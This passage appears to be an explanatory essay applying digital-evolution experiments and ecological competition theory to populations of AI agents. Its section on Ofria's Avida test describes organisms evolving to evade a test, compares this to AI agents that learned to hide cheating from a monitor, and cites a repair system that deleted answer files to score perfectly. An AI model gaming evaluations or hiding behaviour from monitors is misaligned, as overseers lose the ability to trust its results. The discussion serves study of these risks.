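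Ray ran Tierra's programs on a simulated computer for safety. Programs that evolved in a real machine's code might have become viruses that were hard to eradicate, but inside the simulated machine they were only data. An AI agent with a web browser and an email account is not confined in this way.

### What experimenters can control

Avida lets experimenters rerun an ecosystem's history, which a field ecologist can't do with a forest. The same random seed reproduces a run exactly, and a different seed gives an independent repeat under identical conditions. Experimenters can save a whole population and put one of its genomes into another environment months later. They can also make rewards run out, so that organisms have to compete for them. In *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Adami suggested removing one species at a time to see whether the others recover. Avida is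 fast enough to make such experiments practical. Ofria and Wilke put a population of 10,000 through 20,000 generations a day on an ordinary desktop computer, while a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than a decade.

To find out what an instruction does, experimenters replace it with a blank one and check which abilities disappear, much as biologists knock out a gene. For *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000), Adami, Ofria and Collier tested every possible single mutant of a 100-instruction genome. Each instruction had 27 alternatives, which made 2,700 programs. Avida can also record every birth, so researchers can trace any organism's ancestry back to the start.

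Adami argues that such runs are experiments rather than simulations, because the programs actually occupy memory and replicate in it. The runs are therefore real evolution, but they don't model every living community. Adami conceded that Avida provided no information about food webs or predators.

### How a complex ability evolved

Lenski and colleagues used all these tools to study the old biological problem of how natural selection can produce something with many parts, such as an eye, if the parts are useless until they work together. In their experiment, EQU stood in for the eye. In 50 populations, organisms received rewards for all nine tasks, and 23 of the populations evolved EQU. In another 50, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it.

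The second group failed because its populations were not rewarded for keeping the simpler abilities from which EQU could be built. They tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the first group. No particular simpler ability was necessary. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two simpler tasks, in 36 different combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%) and at least once under every combination.

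In one population, the researchers traced the ancestry of the most common final genome through 344 steps, each a birth at which the offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation just before it had destroyed the ability to perform NAND and roughly halved the organism's fitness. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been a necessary step. Knockouts showed that EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

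Lenski and colleagues rewarded useful intermediate steps, which some readers might say biased the experiment. The researchers reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and the populations without them are good evidence for this. The study is a good example of a controlled experiment because the researchers changed one condition, repeated each version 50 times and then tested their explanation by undoing individual mutations. Nobody has comparable evidence for commercial AI agents.

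### A test that selected for evasion

Ofria once set out to study how organisms in Avida cope with high mutation rates. Faster copying would have confused the results, so Ofria tried to prevent it. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from the field.

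Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test always used the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms looked dead in the test but copied themselves faster than their ancestors in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that earned extra processor time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of seeming slow during its test. If it passed, its exact copies weren't tested, because Avida tested only mutants. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

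These programs had no awareness of being tested. A filter that deletes programs that copy quickly in a test keeps all those that copy slowly in it, including any that copy quickly everywhere else. The AI agents that learned to hide their cheating from a monitor went through a similar process during training.

Deliberate breeding has the same weakness when the breeder's criteria have gaps. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, gave more offspring to programs that passed more tests. When it was used to fix a program that sorted lists, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, a variant deleted the files that held the correct answers, and every program then received a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues chose such stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that selection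 can produce results that even experts who are watching closely didn't intend, but not how often this happens.

### What carries over to AI agents

Digital organisms copy themselves because someone built the first one to do so. The ability rarely arises by chance. LaBar and colleagues found it in 75 of a billion random genomes, each 15 instructions long. People copy most deployed agents, so how fast an agent can copy itself matters little.

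Selection can also act on agents that do not copy themselves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like Avida's on agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents received an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. Agents started with 1,000 units and disappeared if they went bankrupt. To replace each one, the system had Claude write a variation on the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged them a unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. In a third version, without payments, the system removed two agents at random per round. Each version ran ten times.

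| Condition | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer in the second market lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Instructions that led to short answers therefore spread. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, so the short answers were usually wrong. Accuracy collapsed even though payment in that market did not depend on it. The agents had no information about the payment rules and no memory, which rules out strategy as the cause. This is good evidence that selection can change AI agents in ways that nobody rewarded, just as it shortened Ray's programs. It is weaker evidence about real markets, where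 a customer who checked the answers would soon stop using an assistant that got nine in ten wrong.

Accuracy also seemed to rise in the version with random removal, where there was no selection. This may be chance, since there were only ten runs, but Claude may also tend to make instructions more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. Avida's mutations have no such tendency, because each wrong instruction is as likely as any other. A forecast for AI agents therefore has to account for which variants people and models tend to produce, as well as which ones survive.

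Learning and planning matter even more. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways for a population to adjust after its environment changes: selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and a process in which agents also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability p, the second succeeds otherwise, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses the first action, its average growth is highest when f = p. A lineage that always made the likelier choice would die out the first time the other action won. Any other f reduces the logarithm of growth per generation by

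R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, R is about 0.19, and the lineage typically grows 18% less per generation than it could.

Selection alone can take arbitrarily long to remove this loss if individuals with the right behavior are rare at first. Inherited learning avoids this delay because individuals without that behavior can improve too. When learning works well enough, searching among variants is faster still. In the most favorable case, trying n variants raises the rate of adaptation by about 2 ln n, so going from 10 variants to 100 doubles the gain, but on hard problems the benefit levels off.

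This weakens one conclusion from the EQU experiment. Blind mutation needed rewards for intermediate stages to produce EQU, but a designer can write it directly, as Lenski and colleagues did with a 19-instruction program. An AI agent that can plan might also assemble a complex ability without passing through useful intermediate stages, so withholding rewards for those stages is weaker protection against such an agent than it was against Avida's organisms.

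The lesson of Ofria's test still applies, and it matters more when agents can learn. Lo and Zhao show that when agents judge their variants against a wrong target, searching more gets them to that target faster while their measured scores improve. If the evaluator in the example treated 0.5 as ideal, agents would settle at 0.5 and keep losing 18% per generation. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Agents that can reason may also recognize a test from much subtler clues than a repeated set of numbers.

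Some newer artificial-life systems narrow the gap between digital organisms and AI agents. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) puts up to 10,000 cells, each with its own neural network, on a grid and compares evolution alone with evolution plus learning during a cell's lifetime. Its premise is that the network that scores best on a fixed benchmark may not do best among competitors. Avida's test environment has the same limitation as a fixed benchmark because it runs each organism alone.

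Ofria's eventual solution is harder to transfer because it required knowing each organism's ancestors, which is easy with 3,600 programs on one computer. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, warn that perfect ancestry records become inefficient or even unworkable in very large artificial-life systems, and they test a way to reconstruct approximate family trees instead. Deployed agents would be harder to trace, since one agent can inherit from several sources. But a company can apply the same idea to agents it runs itself by comparing each new version's behavior in actual use with the previous version's.

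## When competing agents displace one another and when they coexist

In the Avida run that produced EQU, a task earned the same reward no matter how many organisms performed it. But most of the resources AI agents depend on are limited. Someone who has hired one assistant to book a flight doesn't need a second, and a processor that is busy with one agent can't serve another. If two kinds of agent need the same scarce resource, one may drive the other out or both may last. Ecologists have spent about a century working out which to expect.

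**Competitive exclusion** is the displacement of one kind by another that depends on the same limiting resource. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations that don't interbreed have the same **niche** (the conditions and resources under which a kind can maintain its numbers) and live in the same place, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the slower one dies out. The argument also assumes that the shared resource limits both, that conditions stay constant enough for the same kind to keep its advantage, and that there is enough time.

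Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary bank that has two depositors and pays one of them 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. The cap on total savings represents the limited resource, and the depositor with the better rate eventually owns everything. But if the two start with equal savings, the selection formula gives ln 99 / ln(1.0201/1.02), or about 47,000 years, before that depositor holds 99% of the money.

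Hardin did not think that observations alone could refute the principle. If two similar species live side by side for years, a believer concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way. Hardin defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists can also test only as part of a larger theory. A few months later, the ecologist L. C. Cole objected in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) that such a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. Cole's warning also applies to concluding that two AI assistants must have different niches because their market shares are steady. The principle is more useful as a reason to look for the difference and measure it.

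### The equations for two kinds

Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932 worked out the mathematics of exclusion. Their equations extend the logistic equation to two competitors:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much an agent of kind 2 slows the growth of kind 1, relative to an agent of kind 1. If it is 0.5, each agent of kind 2 slows that growth half as much as an agent of kind 1 would. The coefficient a₂₁ measures the effect of kind 1 on kind 2 in the same way.

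Suppose that coding agents (kind 1) and translation agents (kind 2) take jobs on a freelance platform. They mostly do different work, but both translate the text inside apps. The platform could sustain 1,000 coding agents alone or 800 translation agents alone. If a₁₂ = 0.5 and a₂₁ = 0.6, both populations stop changing when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1,000 and N₂ + 0.6N₁ = 800, which gives about 857 coding agents and 286 translation agents. The total of about 1,143 is more than the platform could sustain of either kind alone, because the two kinds together take a wider range of jobs than either does alone.

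To last, each kind has to be able to recover when it is rare. Ecologists call the growth of a kind from very small numbers in an established community an **invasion**. A few coding agents can invade a platform with 800 translation agents if a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. A few translation agents can invade a platform with 1,000 coding agents if a₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. Both are true when

a₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/a₂₁

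and in the example 0.5 < 1.25 < 1.67. Now suppose that an update makes each kind good at most of the other's work, so that both coefficients rise to 0.9. The upper limit falls to 1.11, below K₁/K₂, and the translation agents disappear, although the platform could still sustain 800 of them on their own.

| a₁₂ | a₂₁ | Outcome with K₁ = 1,000 and K₂ = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Both last, at about 857 and 286 |
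| 0.9 | 0.9 | Only coding agents remain |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | Only translation agents remain |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | One kind remains, depending on the starting numbers |

In the last row, each kind harms the other more than it harms itself. This could happen if agents shared leads with their own kind and blocked the other. An early advantage would then decide the outcome. Something similar may have happened in Thomas Park's experiments with two species of flour beetle, which Hardin describes. One species always died out, but under some conditions the surviving species varied. Hardin thought the reason was unclear, and chance could also explain the variation.

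Exclusion can be slow even when it is certain. Once the translation agents are rare, their numbers change at a rate of r₂(1 − 0.9 × 1,000/800), or −0.125r₂. If r₂ is 0.5 per month, they decline by about 6% a month and take just over six years to fall from 100 agents to one.

### Who wins when a resource is scarce

A practical drawback of competition coefficients is that the surest way to measure them is to let the two kinds compete. Around 1980 the ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule that relies on measurements of each kind alone. As Simha (2022) summarizes it, the species that can persist at the lowest level of a shared resource outcompetes the others. Ecologists call this level R* ("R star").

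For AI agents, the resource could be paid jobs. Let R be the number of jobs waiting on a platform. An agent wins bR of them a day, earns v dollars for each and costs c dollars a day to run. If operators add agents that make a profit and shut down those that make a loss, the population holds steady when

R* = c/(vb).

Take jobs that pay $2 each and two invented kinds of agent, one fast and one frugal.

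| | Fast agent | Frugal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs won per day | 0.010R | 0.008R |
| Running cost per day | $6 | $4 |
| R* | 300 jobs | 250 jobs |
| Daily profit with 1,000 jobs waiting | $14 | $12 |
| Daily profit with 250 jobs waiting | −$1 | $0 |

While jobs are plentiful, fast agents earn more and multiply faster. By themselves, they would reduce the backlog to 300 jobs and then stop growing. Frugal agents still make 80 cents a day with a backlog of 300, so they keep multiplying and reduce it to 250, where fast agents lose money. Growth when jobs are plentiful therefore doesn't reliably predict which kind will survive when jobs are scarce.

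If computing power is the scarce resource, scarcity raises its price, and the kind of agent that can still cover its costs at the highest price wins. A company that uses investors' money to cover its agents' losses lowers their R* for as long as the money lasts. Musk's complaint that Grok Bot cost too much relative to its revenue suggests that the size of some agent populations depends on such support.

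Two kinds of agent that share two scarce resources can coexist if a different resource limits each kind and each uses relatively more of the resource that limits it. For example, computing power might limit an assistant that reasons at length and seldom interrupts its owner, while the owner's attention might limit one that uses less computing power but often asks for approval. Simha traces this line of thought to Robert MacArthur, whose approach implied that a community should have as many species as it has separate resources.

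However, more species can coexist than there are resources. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species can live on four resources, and showed that earlier proofs of a limit had all assumed that each species' growth rate rises linearly with the supply of resources. Agents probably violate that assumption, since an agent already working around the clock gains nothing when more jobs are available.

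### Fitness differences and niche differences

The ecologist Peter Chesson separated two influences that the competition coefficients mix together. A fitness difference is one kind's overall advantage as a competitor. A niche difference is the extent to which each kind limits itself more than it limits the other. In the equations above, the overlap between niches is ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁), kind 1's advantage is f = (K₁/K₂)√(a₂₁/a₁₂), and both kinds last if

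ρ < f < 1/ρ.

Before the update, the overlap between coding and translation agents was 0.55 and the coding agents' advantage was 1.37, well under the limit of 1.83. The update reduced their advantage to 1.25, but they still took over because the overlap rose to 0.90, which lowered the limit to 1.11.

Anyone who wants to preserve variety can therefore narrow the fitness difference by giving the weaker kind cheaper computing power, or reduce the overlap by giving the two kinds separate tasks. But if the niches are identical, ρ is 1 and any remaining advantage leads to exclusion, as in Hardin's bank.

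### Why so many kinds of plankton survive

Far more species coexist in nature than a simple reading of the exclusion principle would suggest. Dozens of species of microscopic algae can live in the same well-stirred water, competing for the same light and for nutrients that are scarce in summer. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why one species does not displace the rest.

Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions often change before exclusion is complete. Laboratory animals kept under constant conditions do reach exclusion, because it takes much less time than any change in their environment. Many algae reproduce over days or weeks, so the seasons can shift the advantage to another species before the dominant one has excluded its competitors. Among birds and mammals, exclusion takes much longer than a change of season, so a species can exclude others only if it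 can cope with the full range of conditions.

AI agents could be in any of these situations. A company that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model can switch models within hours, long before other conditions change. But the translation agents in the example would take years to disappear, and their developer could release several new models in that time. The outcome would then depend more on the developer's ability to keep producing competitive models than on any one model.

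Fluctuation can also reduce variety, because a species that is rare in bad times may die out by chance. Hutchinson saw this as the main difficulty with explaining coexistence by fluctuation, because fossils from Linsley Pond showed that several kinds of algae had remained common together for long periods. Fluctuation best preserves variety when each species has its own good periods and can survive the bad ones.

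Having separate places to live helps a weaker competitor survive. Hutchinson doubted that stirred water offered many such places, but lake algae can also live on the bottom. When the water is too calm to keep them afloat, algae of the genus *Melosira* sink to the bottom and apparently wait there without reproducing. A disk is an even safer refuge for an agent because its weights cost little to store and do not age, although someone has to decide to run them again. An agent can also escape a stronger competitor by working inside a private company network or in a language that the competitor handles badly.

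Predators can also preserve variety. Hutchinson and MacArthur worked out in conversation that two competitors can sometimes coexist if a predator limits only one of them, or if each has its own predator. A filter that blocks the most common kind of bot may likewise help rarer kinds persist.

A species may depend on a less efficient competitor. Some algae, for example, need vitamins that other species release. Likewise, a shopping assistant that uses price data from another company's agents would work less well if it displaced those agents. Hutchinson thought that predators and vitamins could explain the coexistence of a few extra species, but not dozens.

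### Rewards that run out in Avida

Avida lets experimenters study coexistence without seasons, separate places or predators. T. F. Cooper and Charles Ofria were among the first to do so, in 2002. In their set-up, each task had its own stock, and the reward for performing the task shrank as other organisms used up that stock. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (Olson, 2013) lists their work among earlier studies of how one ancestor's descendants split into several species in Avida.

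Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) used this set-up in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*. They supplied nine resources, one for each logic task, at equal rates to a well-mixed population of 3,000 organisms. Every run began with a simple organism that could perform none of the tasks. They varied the supply over six orders of magnitude and ran each level 25 times. They counted organisms as one species if they were closely related by descent.

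When resources were very scarce, the tasks used more energy than they provided, and the organisms lived on the basic energy they all received. At intermediate supply, populations split into several species, up to six in a single run. At the highest supply, one fast-growing specialist dominated. The simplest tasks provided enough energy for the whole population, so species that performed harder ones could not establish themselves.

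The variety at intermediate supply arose because rare organisms had an advantage. An organism that used a neglected resource gained more than one that used a popular resource, and it lost this advantage as its descendants multiplied. Chow and colleagues confirmed this for a community of six species by reintroducing each at low numbers, and all six recovered. Each species also used more of at least one resource than any other species did. One relied on a single resource and another used five, so coexistence did not require every species to be a narrow specialist.

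More investment won't necessarily leave one kind of AI agent dominant. Chow and colleagues kept the population at 3,000 organisms, so extra resources could not support more of them and eventually stopped being scarce. In a market, by contrast, more money pays for more agents, which may use up the new supply and bring competition back.

Generalists are another complication. Moreno and colleagues set up a version of Avida with a separate resource for each task, and limited each organism to rewards from two tasks to keep generalists from disrupting specialization. Chow and colleagues got several species without such a limit, but their organisms had to evolve each ability separately and use processor time to perform it. A large language model comes with thousands of abilities, so a single kind of agent could occupy many niches at once.

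### Learners that specialize

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) argues that competition alone is enough to turn identical learners into specialists. The learners are small statistical programs, not language-model agents. In each trial, eight of them make predictions for 500 rounds in one of six fields, such as cryptocurrency prices, weather or New York taxi traffic. Each round has one condition, such as a rising or falling market, and every learner chooses one of five prediction methods. Only the learner with the best score updates, increasing its confidence in the method it used and its preference weight for that condition.

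Li's index of specialization is 1 − H/log n, where H is the entropy (a measure of spread) of a learner's preference weights and n is the number of condition types. The index is 0 if the weights are equal and 1 if all the weight is on one type. The last column of the table converts the average scores into the weight a learner would give its favorite of four types if the other three had equal weights.

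| Version | Average index | Weight on favorite type |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for winning in preferred conditions | 0.75 | about 92% |
| No bonus | 0.33 | about 70% |
| Random choice of method | 0.13 | about 53% |

The version without a bonus matters most because Li claims that specialization does not need an incentive. Li's supporting proof assumes that k learners with the same specialty share the value V of that type of condition, so each receives V/k minus a cost. Most of the result follows from this assumption. *Negative frequency‐dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population* describes a simpler game in which genetically identical foragers must each choose one of two foods. Sharing alone divides them between the foods, because those that choose the less crowded food eat better.

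The proof also contains a mistake. Li concludes that two learners with identical preferences can't be in a stable arrangement when there are more learners than types of condition. The proof gives a learner that moves to a specialty with k learners a share of V/(k − 1), but the share should be V/(k + 1) because the newcomer adds to the crowd. If eight learners are in pairs across four equally valuable types, each gets V/2, and one that moved would get V/3. No learner gains by moving, so the pairs are stable. Sharing spreads the learners out evenly but doesn't force every learner to be different.

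The experiments are a separate test because their algorithm never splits a payoff. Without the bonus, the preference weights don't affect who wins. They only record where a learner has won, so even random choices produce an index of 0.13. The rise to 0.33 is modest evidence that when a learner happens to win a few rounds in rising markets, it can get better at predicting them and then win more often.

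The specialization in Li's experiments may depend on the rule that losers learn nothing. Li expects softer competition to weaken specialization but did not test this. Deployed agents can often learn from a competitor's success, and in Vaid's experiments agents copied a successful idea after seeing it once, which made them more alike. Li also kept all eight learners until the end of every trial, so Li's experiments can't show whether specializing protects a kind of agent from displacement.

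Li reports that diverse populations performed 26.5% better than populations in which every member used the single best method. The study did not compare the diverse populations with a single learner that always switched to the best method for the conditions. For AI, that is the relevant comparison, because one general-purpose model may be able to do the work of several specialists.

### Specialization among deployed models

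OpenAI's Dots are a small example of models with different niches, because OpenAI sends their tasks to different models. Large and small models can coexist in such a product as long as neither is the better choice for every task. OpenAI can remove these niches as easily as it creates them. GPT-6.2 Sol is much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, which removes much of the reason to keep Astra.

Darwin expected competition to be most severe between close relatives, because they have nearly the same habits and needs. Hardin quotes his example from Yorkshire, where longhorns displaced the old black cattle and shorthorns later displaced the longhorns. A new AI model is likewise most likely to displace its predecessor, since it can do the same tasks for the same customers.

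The rival assistants Muse and Grok Bot both gained users quickly in the autumn of 2026, but populations far below their carrying capacities barely affect each other, so this growth doesn't show that the two can coexist. A better test would come after growth slows. If an assistant with a small share of users recovers whenever its share falls, it probably has its own niche. Analysts would also need shares for each type of task, because two companies with equal overall shares could be serving entirely different customers.

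### Does exclusion theory predict that AI will displace people?

One could argue from Hardin's conditions that AI agents will displace people, because the two compete for the same limited resources, agents will need less to do the same work, and complete competitors cannot coexist. Unlike Hendrycks's argument about selfish traits, this one requires only that agents need fewer resources than people.

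Within a particular kind of paid work, people and agents often compete for the same resource, as the theory assumes. In the example with $2 jobs, a person who needs $120 a day and wins jobs twice as fast as the fast agents has an R* of 3,000 waiting jobs. Once frugal agents have reduced the backlog to 250, that person earns $10 a day. The theory predicts that people will stop doing this work for a living. N here counts only people in one occupation, so a fall in N does not mean that the human population has shrunk. Someone who gives up translation may find another job or live on savings.

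People as a species need resources such as food, land, water and energy. Agents don't eat, but their data centers use land, water and electricity, so the niches overlap a little. If an additional agent took only a hundredth as much from people's resources as an additional person does, a₂₁ would be 0.01, with people as kind 2. Even with this small overlap, the competition equations imply that agents could exclude people if the agents' carrying capacity were more than 100 times that of people. This isn't a forecast, since nobody has measured these coefficients and people can limit how much land and power data centers get.

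The premise that agents will need less is already plausible for many tasks, but probably not for all. Some customers want a human nurse or teacher, which gives people a niche that cheaper agents can't easily enter. Economists would add that computing power spent on one job is unavailable for another, so people may have a comparative advantage in some work even if agents are better at everything. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect some work to remain, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on, which is what R* depends on.

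The argument also holds only if conditions are stable and there is enough time. Variety often persists when conditions keep changing, as it seems to among the plankton, but change helps only those who can keep up with it. A developer can retrain a model far faster than a person can learn a new profession. Variety also doesn't protect any particular species. In the Avida experiments of Chow and colleagues, a new species occasionally displaced two existing ones at once, and the total number of species often recovered as others evolved. Likewise, an economy with many kinds of agents could be diverse and still have little paid work for people.

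Finally, the argument assumes that nobody interferes with the competition. Hardin noted that people interfere all the time. Businesses form cartels or make their products slightly different, workers form unions and win minimum wages, and governments pass laws against monopolies. People also own the computers that agents run on and can decide how many to run, so for now they set the carrying capacity of their own competitors. The assumption of no interference is the argument's weakest premise while people keep that control, but it becomes stronger if agents can obtain money and computing power without permission. Hardin warned that a monopoly can use the power it gains to extend itself, which is a reason to set limits before any competitor dominates.

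## What happens when many copies want the same scarce resource

The competition equations also cover crowding within a kind, where each added agent slightly slows the growth of the others. They describe average demand over weeks or months. But a resource can also fail when too many agents try to use it in the same second, even if average demand is well below capacity. Agents of one kind are prone to this because they run the same model, read the same information and tend to reach the same conclusion at the same time.

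Suppose 100 agents share a server with room for 60, and each requests access with probability one half in every round, so average demand is 50. If the agents decide independently, the number of requests has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, and demand exceeds 60 in about 2% of rounds. If all 100 make the same choice as one another in every round, demand is either 0 or 100, so they overload the server half the time and leave it idle the other half. Each agent requests access equally often in both cases, so testing a single agent can't reveal the difference.

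Most populations fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. When N agents each request access with probability p, the variance of the number of requests is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.1 between agents raises the standard deviation of demand from 5 to 16.5. If demand roughly follows a bell curve, overloads occur in about 26% of rounds. An operator who accepts overloads in 2% of rounds could let about 100 independent agents share the 60 places, but only about 70 correlated ones. Acting alike therefore lowers the carrying capacity even if each agent uses no more than before.

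Increasing the number of agents and places together helps only if the agents are independent. A million independent agents would almost never overload 600,000 places, because their random differences cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, a million would still overload them about a quarter of the time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated how much variance averaging cannot remove for seven language models that traded in 64 invented market situations. After they set aside trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value could explain, averaging over any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. Even a huge panel would therefore be only about as steady as two independent traders.

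### The minority game

The economist Brian Arthur described the problem in 1994 with a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. If everyone uses the same method and it predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the prediction fails. In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the **minority game**. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. They all know which side won each of the last m rounds. As *Minority Games* (2008) explains, each agent starts with a few randomly drawn strategies, which prescribe a choice for every possible record of those m rounds, and follows the strategy that would have done best so far.

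Agents that remember the last m rounds can encounter 2ᵐ possible histories. If this number is small compared with the number of agents, N, many agents hold similar strategies and crowd onto the same side. *Quantifying a certain "advantage law"* (2003) places the change in behavior at a ratio 2ᵐ/N of about 0.34. For 101 agents that remember two rounds, the ratio is 0.04, and they coordinate worse than if they tossed coins. With a memory of six rounds, the ratio is 0.63, and they do better than coin tosses without communicating, because the longer memory allows more distinct strategies.

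In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had language models play the game to find out how much a better model is worth once competitors have it too. They used a mix of 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, agents saw the last three results and won or lost one point.

| Pro agents among the 11 | Pro's average payoff minus Flash-Lite's |
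|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose that each Flash-Lite agent leans toward one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and that each Pro agent notices the lean and picks the other side with probability q. While Pro agents are few, the other side stays less crowded and they gain. They lose this advantage when their own pull matches the crowd's, which happens when their share of the population reaches

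f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737. These values give a share of 14% for Pro, close to the 13% at which its measured advantage vanished. If users switched to whichever model was earning more, Pro's share should settle near this level rather than grow until Flash-Lite disappeared.

The experiment was small, with one to three runs per mix. The predicted share could lie anywhere from 7% to 25%, and the single Pro agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The loss with six Pro agents is clearer, but special insight isn't needed to explain it, because six agents that choose the same side are always the majority. When all 11 agents used Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 for 11 Flash-Lite agents and an expected 0.25 for agents choosing by coin toss.

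One remedy is to add randomness, but the right amount depends on how common the model is. By the same equations, six Pro agents would have to replace about 86% of their decisions with coin tosses to regain any advantage, and a better model would then be of little use. When the researchers gave every agent a private random number, Pro's choices became less correlated in two of three mixes, but its advantage did not return. Judging from the logs, few choices probably depended on the number.

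### Why copies find it hard to differ

Two identical programs that use no randomness must give the same answer to the same input, even if both can work out that they ought to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models, which do have some randomness, share this problem. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a color or a disease, and counted how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer.

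| Reward | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Only if the answers match | 31% | 72% |
| Only if the answers differ | 4% | 27% |

The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure thing. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. The answers date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. Pairing different models or raising the randomness of their output made agreement rarer. This helped when answers had to differ but hurt when they had to match, as they would for agents settling on a common file format or meeting time.

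Learning doesn't necessarily make copies behave differently either. In *The Symmetry Trap* (2026), Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues proved that learners that start with identical parameters stay identical, even in games where players do better by choosing differently. They end up in an equilibrium that is often worse for everyone. Differences in design let learners escape this equilibrium only if they exceed a threshold.

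### Johnson's experiment with seven agents

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examines which features of a population cause overload. In the study, seven agents compete for a resource with one to six places. They run six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one GPT-2 model used twice. The models have 124 million to 410 million parameters, small enough to run in a car or on a medical device without an internet connection.

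In each round, an agent's model reads how many agents requested access in each of the last ten rounds and predicts the next number. Code outside the agent, which knows the capacity, converts this prediction into a probability F that demand will fit. The agent then requests access with probability

dF + (1 − d)(1 − F)

where d is its disposition, a number from 0 to 1. If F is 80%, an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and requests access 80% of the time, while one with d = 0 does the opposite and requests it 20% of the time. Agents gain a point for requesting access when there is room or holding back when there isn't, and otherwise lose one.

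Johnson varied four things independently: whether the agents run different models ("nature"), whether they adjust their dispositions through reinforcement learning ("nurture"), whether they form groups with similar dispositions ("culture"), and the number of places. The first three produce five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Different models | Learning | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
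| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

Overload is the share of rounds in which requests exceed the number of places. Johnson calculated it mathematically for levels 1 and 2 and ran levels 3 to 5 for 500 rounds, 20 times at each capacity. With fewer than four places, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 had the least, falling almost to zero when places were plentiful. The ranking changed when there were places for about half the agents, and it changed at about the same ratio in populations of 11 and 15.

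Grouping reduced overload when places were scarce. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent acting alone. A group that moves together adds the square of its size to the swings in demand, so this split contributes 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 if all seven move together. Grouping cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were two places, but raised it by 8.9 points when there were ten places for 15 agents.

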